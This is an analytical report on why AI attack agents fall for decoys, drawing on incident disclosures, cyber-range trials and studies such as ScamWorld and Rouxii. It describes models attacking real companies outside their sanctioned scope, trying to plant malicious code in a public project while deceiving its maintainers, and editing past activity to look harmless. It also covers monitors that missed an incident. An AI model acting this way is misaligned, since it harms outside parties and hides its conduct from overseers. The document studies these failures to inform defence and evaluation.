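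Experiments with edited versions of the run suggest that the model's stated belief had little effect on what it did. Anthropic inserted clearer signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to its plan. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model went ahead in about 45 per cent of replays with or without the added signs. When a line of output stated that the host was live on the public internet, the model no longer attempted the upload by that route. In 22 per cent of those replays, it looked for a simulated way to do it.

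A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90 per cent of the time when it was the last thing the model read, but only 40 per cent of the time when three of the model's own turns followed it. Anthropic suspects that the model keeps going mainly because it has already been going. Tools that examine the model's internal activity found weak signs of doubts that it did not write down, but Anthropic treats this evidence as inconclusive.

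The other three models were wrong in different ways.

| Model | What it believed about the target | What it neglected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It was part of a simulated internet | Evidence that its own copies recognised as real |
| Internal research model | It was part of a replica of the internet, until the model recognised a real company | Much of the evidence against the replica |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It was a real company that had joined the exercise | Whether anyone had given permission |
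| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It belonged to the exercise | Whether it belonged to an unrelated third party |

After its assigned target shut down, the internal research model at least ran tests to find out whether the internet was real, but it wrongly concluded that it wasn't. Separate copies judged that 66 per cent of its evidence pointed to the real internet, while the model itself had read only 31 per cent that way. The model stopped when it recognised the name of a real company, but that was partly luck, since it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays from the same point.

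When asked during the attack, Claude Opus 4.7 said 89 per cent of the time that its target was real, and 75 per cent of the time it also said that it had authorisation. In replays, additional proof that the company existed barely changed how often the model went on accessing the site (69 per cent without the proof, 67 per cent with it). A notice that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23 per cent, nearly all of which was only reading, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. The model was mistaken about permission, so being better at recognising real targets would not have helped it.

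Two of the models might have stopped if they had been able to. When Anthropic changed the internal model's instructions to let it end a broken task without penalty, the model always ended the task within four turns of finding its target gone. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and then tried to end its task, but the command did not work. It tried seven more times during the run.

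Newer models do better, though it's hard to tell by how much. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the test cannot show what they would do on a real network that they mistook for a simulation.

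### AISI's ten runs

AISI's incident happened in the same month as Anthropic's first disclosure, and people often mention the two together. However, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the models in Anthropic's incidents reached the internet because of an error, whereas AISI had deliberately given its agents access. AISI wanted the agents to be able to download tools. Its staff had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because they had not thought it necessary.

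AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models on two cyber ranges. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website that later agents found and used. Most of the actions also belonged to one long effort by a single agent, so nine in 43 is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would take such actions.

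In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceive its maintainers. The Record reported that the maintainers had no connection with the evaluation. One of them refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI has not established that the agents in these cases acted on a mistaken belief, as Mythos 5 did when it uploaded to PyPI. It says that it cannot yet be certain when the agents understood that their actions were real, and that its analysis "presents a mixed picture". Its technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), refers to "what were, in practice, real people and organisations", which does not settle whether the agents thought those people and organisations were real.

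There is better evidence of persistence. The task was hard, and AISI says the agents acted as they did to complete it. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to think that no solution existed within the permitted scope. That false belief can make going out of scope seem necessary without making outsiders seem fictional. But the error can't be the whole explanation, because other agents went out of scope even when they had the instructions they needed.

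When someone publicly questioned its code, an agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. This shows that the agent understood how the maintainers might react, but not that it thought they were real, because it might also have expected characters in a realistic exercise to read the page and object.

AISI's findings are therefore evidence that the agents persisted, but they don't establish whether the agents knew they were dealing with real people. Replays like those Anthropic ran of its own incidents could help answer this by telling the agents plainly that the maintainers are real and checking whether they still approach them. Anthropic says it plans to assess the AISI transcripts too.

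### Why the known cases are a skewed sample

Defenders can describe only the agents they notice. Suppose half of all attacking agents are noisy and half are quiet, and defenders catch 90 per cent of the noisy ones and 10 per cent of the quiet ones. Nine out of ten agents in the defenders' records will then be noisy, and anyone who studies those records will conclude that agents are careless. This may partly explain ARTEX's prominence, since by default it does not hide its activity, which comes in the bursts that defenders look for.

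The most detailed accounts often depend on an attacker's mistake, because operators who keep their records private leave much less to publish. Pasquini and colleagues mention a campaign in which investigators learned which model and harness the attacker used from logs the attacker had accidentally exposed. In the South Korean bank case, CrowdStrike found personal details of a suspect while analysing sessions from AI coding tools and related infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026).

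Published campaigns also overrepresent success. A bank that loses customer data has to respond and may have to announce the loss, while an agent that tries 500 sites and gets into none leaves only a few lines in each site's logs. Published campaigns can therefore make agents look both clumsier and more successful than they are. These biases don't cancel out, because one affects estimates of how visible agents are and the other, how often they succeed.

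Public knowledge of these incidents also depends on who can see them and wants to report them. Anthropic could follow GTG-1002 because the group used its service, but someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer leaves no such record with a developer. Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators suspected the July disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI were a stunt to show off powerful models. A developer could equally have reasons to keep an embarrassing incident quiet. Anthropic has given METR, an independent research organisation, access to its transcripts and staff, which should make Anthropic's account easier to judge.

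The laboratories' own records have an advantage over crime reports because someone can count the runs in which nothing happened. AISI has searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access, which contained a fourth. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four and nothing else as serious.

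A search can miss an incident even when the set of transcripts is complete. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, and it missed the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor also treated the activity as simulated, because the model had repeatedly stated that everything was.

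## Do agents fail for want of judgement or of capability?

Claude Mythos 5 carried out a difficult attack on real companies while writing that they were part of a simulation. It had the skill but misread where it was. The judgement hypothesis is that agents mostly fail in this way when a network resists them. It combines four claims: agents have the technical skill to succeed, what they read contains evidence of deception, they do not let that evidence guide their actions, and this explains most of their failures. This matters to defenders because decoys could keep working against models that are much better at breaking in if the problem is judgement, whereas more skilled models will soon get past the same defences if the problem is skill.

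### Can the agents do the technical work?

To show that an agent has the skill, a trial has to run it on the same network without the traps. Tracebit came close to this in its October trial. GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek reached at least one objective in 39 of 40 runs when the account held only standard canaries, and in none of 40 runs when nine more traps were added. The real weaknesses were the same both times and the agents had shown they could exploit them, so lack of skill does not explain why they then failed.

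This isn't true of every network. Tracebit writes in another post that agents can now run the 32-step attack in AISI's range The Last Ones "in minutes", but Mythos Preview usually failed to finish it. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, which had no reported decoys, while the newer Astra models solved it in every run they completed. Some of the small models in *Optional Traps* repeatedly sent requests to an address that did not exist, an error that no defence had caused. Failures like these can't be attributed to poor judgement without the necessary comparison.

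### Does the evidence help an agent that cannot read it?

The main evidence that agents overlook signs of deception comes from Rouxii, an attack agent. Its language model chooses from a fixed set of probes, reads the results and judges whether each service is real or a decoy. Cordeiro and colleagues ran two versions of Rouxii on the same networks, with the same probes and the same three downloadable models, changing only the information about deception in the prompt. Of the study's 1,544 reports, 792 came from these two versions and the rest from two other attack tools.

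| | Ordinary prompt | Prompt about deception |
|---|---|---|
| All decoys correctly identified | 189 of 1,008 (19%) | 979 of 1,008 (97%) |
| Decoys of a remote-login service | 98 of 144 (68%) | 141 of 144 (98%) |
| Decoys of industrial equipment | 91 of 864 (11%) | 838 of 864 (97%) |
| Real login services mistaken for decoys | 7 of 142 (5%) | 1 of 142 (1%) |

The software logged signs of deception for 853 of the 857 industrial decoys that the agents judged with the ordinary prompt, and for all 861 that they judged with the longer one. The agents therefore had the evidence available under both prompts but made much use of it under only one.

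However, besides telling the model to be careful, the longer prompt explained what the signs meant and gave a rule for classifying decoys, and the software attached labelled signs to each probe result. *Say Shibboleth*, the 2026 study of how to identify attacking agents, describes it as a prompt with "specific honeypot-detection clues". A model that misses a decoy because it doesn't know what the signs mean is hardly showing poor judgement. Cordeiro and colleagues once refer to "a knowledge gap in the LLMs", which fits their results better than their slogan about framing.

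The results for Gemma 4, one of the three models, support this reading. With the ordinary prompt, it correctly identified all 48 login decoys and all 48 real login services, but none of the 288 industrial decoys. A model with generally poor judgement should have made mistakes with both kinds of service. Gemma more likely had enough knowledge of how ordinary login services behave, but too little of how industrial equipment does. Knowledge may not be the whole explanation, because the other two models missed many of the login decoys, even though their training data presumably also included plenty about such services.

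The 97 per cent figure was also not checked against real industrial equipment. The test network had none, so an agent that called all such equipment fake would have been right every time. The login results are more reliable because the network had real services as well as decoys. In that test, the longer prompt raised correct identification from 68 to 98 per cent and reduced false alarms, a real but much smaller improvement.

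### Do agents use what they already know?

A better test of judgement would use a kind of deception that the models already understand. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with online fraud. The researchers rebuilt 363 scam websites, such as fake shops and investment schemes, and asked agents to carry out tasks on them for a user. Each site displayed a sign of the fraud before the step that would cause harm, such as a payment. The researchers also built 53 legitimate sites in the same way. Agents completed 94 to 100 per cent of the tasks on these sites, so they had the technical skill.

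When asked whether a site was a scam, the agents identified 97 per cent of the scams and mistook at most 9 per cent of the legitimate sites for scams. When running errands on scam sites, they stopped and reported something suspicious in only 75 per cent of runs, and completed the harmful step in 22 per cent. In separate runs, the same models recognised 95 per cent of the sites that had deceived them. Unlike most of the Rouxii agents facing industrial decoys, these agents had the knowledge they needed but often did not use it.

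Wu and colleagues then added a sentence to the user's request, warning the agent that some websites might be scams and telling it to check before paying or sharing details. The sentence contained no facts about how scams work. Across the three models they tested it on, the average share of runs in which the agent took the harmful step fell by 24 percentage points, from about 25 per cent to nearly zero. The agents also completed 3 per cent fewer of the tasks on legitimate sites, a drop too small for blanket refusal to explain the result.

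This supports the judgement hypothesis more strongly than Rouxii does, though it concerns a different kind of task. The sites displayed their warning signs openly, and the researchers had added the sign themselves on about half of them, while a good decoy is designed to have none. The agents took the harmful step in 492 runs. They mentioned a specific risk beforehand in 220 of these, but in the other 272 they may have failed to notice the danger rather than ignored it. Some of their successes may also have owed little to careful reading, since 817 of the 1,700 runs in which they stopped and reported a site ended before the decisive evidence was on the screen.

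### Why a warning can make an attacker worse

In Tracebit's trial of ten models, a warning hindered attacking agents. It should have helped them if they also fail because they forget to be suspicious. Cox reports that warned agents were significantly less likely to reach the worst outcomes, but does not give the size of the effect. Tracebit's *AI Agents vs. Canaries* describes the result as fewer full compromises.

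The two results are easier to reconcile if we consider the agents' aims. An agent that stops on a scam website protects its user, but an intruder's agent that stops has failed, so suspicion helps it only if it can tell which targets are real. The warned agents may have avoided genuine targets as well as canaries. In the work of Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, a prompt about traps similarly made GPT-4o reject 94 per cent of harmless texts.

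Cox points out that defenders can't normally use this effect because they don't write the attacker's prompt. In a later trial, Tracebit got round this by planting the fake security report that labelled real targets as canaries. With this report as the only added trap, the four models that had reached an objective in 39 of 40 runs did so in 2 of 40. These agents acted on evidence of deception, and their attacks failed because that evidence was false. This was still a failure of judgement, since they had the skill to reach the targets and could have tested the report's claims. But it contradicts the claim that agents fail because they ignore such evidence, and training an agent to take warnings more seriously could make this mistake more common.

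### When is a suspected trap worth touching?

In the Honeyquest questionnaire, models that had named a trap still marked bait for attack 73 per cent of the time. Whether this was poor judgement depends on what they would have lost by attacking the bait.

Suppose an agent finds a password file and thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that it is a trap, which would set off an alarm if used. If the file is genuine, it is worth 10 points to the agent. With no penalty for alarms, using the file is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 points on average, so the agent should use it even though it is probably a trap. With a penalty of 20 points, the average falls to 3 − 0.7 × 20 = −11, and the agent should leave the file alone. The break-even penalty is 3 / 0.7, or about 4.3 points.

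If p is the chance that a target is a trap, V the value of a genuine prize and C the penalty for setting off an alarm, touching the target is worth (1 − p)V − pC on average. The agent should therefore touch it whenever C is less than V(1 − p)/p. Even an agent that is 95 per cent sure of a trap should touch it if the penalty is less than a nineteenth of the prize's value. When alarms carry no penalty, an agent has reason to hold back only if it is certain of a trap or if touching the target takes effort. An agent that weighed its options perfectly would then identify many traps and touch them anyway, so its recognition of traps would have almost no relation to its avoidance of them. *Hacking the Hackers* found this lack of relation and treats it as a weakness of the models, but describes no penalty for marking a trap.

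Attackers differ in how much they lose when they set off an alarm. A criminal trying thousands of companies from disposable accounts loses little when one of them notices, while a spy who spent months getting into a single network could lose all of that work. The loss also depends on how defenders respond. An intruder loses almost nothing if nobody answers the alarm, but if a gateway cuts the agent off, the agent loses whatever it expected to gain from the rest of its run. If that was 8, the password file in the example is no longer worth touching (3 − 0.7 × 8 = −2.6). A quick response may therefore make a well-informed agent more careful with bait, which would protect the real targets near the bait but produce fewer alerts.

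*ScamWorld* offers some evidence that agents' harmful steps can't be explained entirely by a belief that nothing was at stake. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible reduced the share of harmful steps by only 1 percentage point, though many agents may have assumed this already.

Their caution also depended heavily on the kind of loss. After raising a concern, agents went ahead in 328 of 1,433 runs that involved a payment (23 per cent), but in only 3 of 360 that involved login credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. So they can act on suspicion, at least for some kinds of request. Wu and colleagues found that the agents most often justified a suspicious payment by pointing to the user's instructions, sometimes treating a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees. On 105 tasks, different models raised the same main concern but made opposite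 decisions. The overall pattern looks more like separate habits about money and passwords, perhaps from training, than a consistent weighing of possible losses. An agent with such habits could do well against one kind of trap and badly against another, even if it recognised both equally well.

### When should an agent give up on a target?

Besides raising alarms, a decoy takes up time the agent could spend on other machines. Xie and colleagues, at Pennsylvania State University, studied this as a budgeting problem. An agent has a fixed amount of money for running its model and a list of machines that seem vulnerable, some of which are decoys. It must repeatedly decide which machine to work on, and whether to continue with one it has begun to suspect is a decoy. It tries to get into as many genuine machines as possible before the money runs out.

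The method gives each machine a score of bV − (1 − b)P − μc, and the agent works on the machine with the highest score. Here b is an estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely the machine is to be genuine, V is the severity of its weakness, and P is the typical loss from entering a decoy. The first two terms are the same calculation as for the password file. The last term subtracts c, the money already spent on that machine, multiplied by μ, which rises when the agent is spending faster than planned.

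The researchers compared this method with choosing machines at random and with giving every machine an equal share of the budget. The average numbers of genuine machines the agent got into, over three runs, were:

| Budget | Scoring method | Equal shares | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| $3 | 2.33 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| $5 | 3.66 | 3.00 | 2.33 |

With a budget of one dollar, the agent could get into hardly any machines, so its choices made no difference. With five dollars, better choices gained it about one more machine per run. It got into 11 machines in three runs, compared with 9 and 7, so the effect is plausible but far from certain.

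Removing the term for money already spent had a much larger effect. Even with five dollars, the average fell from 3.66 to 0.33, because the agent kept paying for work on machines where it was making no progress. It touched no decoys in those runs, so a count of traps avoided would have made its worst performance look like its best. Past spending is useful information here, even though it can't be recovered, because a machine that has already taken a lot of work without result will probably take more.

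The rule for giving up was part of the harness, so a developer can supply some of this judgement without improving the model. But skill limited the results more than judgement did. The network had 12 genuine machines and eight decoys, and the agent had the skill to get into at most four of the genuine ones. Better choices made a difference of about one machine on this network. The model was OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, and a current model could probably get into many more machines.

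### Does judgement improve with training?

The judgement hypothesis contrasts judgement with capability in the narrow, technical sense, but in everyday language reading a situation well is also a capability. If models get better at it along with everything else, the hypothesis may be true of today's agents but no longer hold next year.

Tracebit says that it has already found more capable models harder to deceive. Against all nine traps in the October trial, GPT-6 Astra reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs, Claude Opus in 3 and GLM in 2, while the other four models never did. Yet Astra had no obvious advantage when only the standard canaries were present, completing an average of 2.4 objectives per run compared with 2.48 across all seven models. Its greater resistance to the traps therefore probably came from something other than skill at the attacks themselves, although the number of objectives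 is a rough measure of skill. Astra reached no objectives against the nine traps when it ran in the ARTEX harness, so its advantage did not carry over.

*ScamWorld* also shows that models with similar skill can differ a lot in judgement. On the legitimate sites, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed every task and GPT-5.6 Luna completed 94 per cent. But on the scam sites, DeepSeek took the harmful step in 35 per cent of runs and Luna in 11 per cent. In the AgentTrap tests, Claude models refused to hand over a key that other models gave away. Their refusal may reflect training to protect credentials more than a general ability to recognise traps.

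Anthropic has tested the effect of training more directly. After the Mythos 5 incident, it measured biased reasoning, the tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. Another model scored this from 1 (best) to 10 in 12 simulated scenarios, each run five times. Mythos 5 averaged about 5.2 halfway through a late stage of its training. Anthropic then continued training from that point in two ways. The version it released ended at about 4.1, and a version given more training on appropriate boundaries ended at about 2.8. Some of the extra exercises gave the model a task that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and rewarded it only if it accepted failure.

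The two versions had the same starting point, so this is good evidence that training can improve at least one part of judgement, but the improvement isn't automatic. Anthropic had left early versions of these exercises out of Mythos 5 because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and because its staff found the version without them more usable. It now considers that a mistake. Mythos Preview, an earlier model, had averaged about 2.4, so this kind of judgement got worse in Mythos 5 before improving to about 1.6 in Mythos 5.1.

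The scenarios tested whether a model respects boundaries, but an intruder would want a different kind of judgement. An attacking agent that learned to accept failure might leave a decoy sooner, but it might also give up on a real target that was merely difficult. However, attackers can train their own models, and published research on decoys may help them. Tracebit expects its findings to enter models' training data before long.

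### How many failures does judgement explain?

The claim that poor judgement explains most failures has the least support, partly because the design of a test largely determines which failures it produces. Most agents could exploit weaknesses in Tracebit's account within minutes, so when Tracebit added traps, the traps caused nearly all the new failures. Zero Energy mainly tested skill. If the two sets of failures were combined, the result would depend more on how many runs each organisation did than on the agents. Real companies have both kinds of obstacle, in proportions that none of these trials measured.

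Even on Zero Energy, the distinction between judgement and capability is not entirely clear. AISI attributed the Astra models' success partly to forming hypotheses about the network and testing them. Learning from evidence and changing course in this way is close to judgement, although the models were working out how the systems worked, not whether they were genuine.

Some failures come from neither poor judgement nor a lack of capability. In an earlier Tracebit trial, five models attacked an account that held a decoy secret containing text designed to trigger their safety training. Cox reports that, with the text, the share of runs in which the agent completed any attack fell from 91 to 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 gained administrator rights in 93 per cent of runs without the text and in none with it. It clearly had the skill, and refusing to continue an attack is arguably the right decision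 from its developer's point of view. An attacker could avoid this failure by using a model without such training, which would not make the agent more skilled or better at recognising decoys.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

According to hrbrmstr, Prinos and colleagues, whose questionnaire tested models without a harness, have called for tests that include one. Such a test could also separate the effects of skill, knowledge, judgement and incentives if it kept the same network, with the same real weaknesses, and each variation changed only one thing from a standard version. In the standard version, the network would contain decoys and the agent would know that it would not be penalised for setting off alarms.

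| Change to the standard version | What the comparison would reveal |
|---|---|
| Remove the decoys | Failures that remain come from a lack of skill, or from refusals |
| Add a fact sheet on recognising decoys | If the agent does better, it had lacked knowledge |
| Add a reminder to check whether each target is real, but no facts | If the agent does better, it had knowledge that it was not using |
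| End the run at the first alarm, and tell the agent so | If the agent touches fewer traps, it had been responding to incentives |
| Label every decoy truthfully | If the agent still touches decoys, it is failing to act on what it knows |

Longer prompts can change a model's behaviour whatever they contain, so agents without the fact sheet would need a text of equal length on another subject. The researchers would also have to count both the traps touched and the real targets reached, because otherwise an agent that started avoiding everything would appear to have improved.

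To measure judgement more precisely, the researchers could pause the run before each risky action and ask a separate copy of the model how likely the target is to be a decoy. In the version where an alarm ends the run, they could then calculate the expected value of touching the target from that estimate, the target's value and the value of the rest of the run. An agent that touched a target with a negative expected value would have acted against its own model's estimate. If the estimate itself was badly wrong, the error would be one of recognition. A reasonable gamble that set off an alarm would not count as an error.

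The experiment would need more runs than most existing trials have had. It would need about 93 runs of each version, or 558 for each model, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50 and 30 per cent. Tracebit's October trial had 773 runs but only about ten for each combination of model and traps, which is enough to detect a fall from nearly always to never but not a moderate effect. Repeating the experiment on an older and a newer model from the same developer would also show whether judgement improves along with skill.
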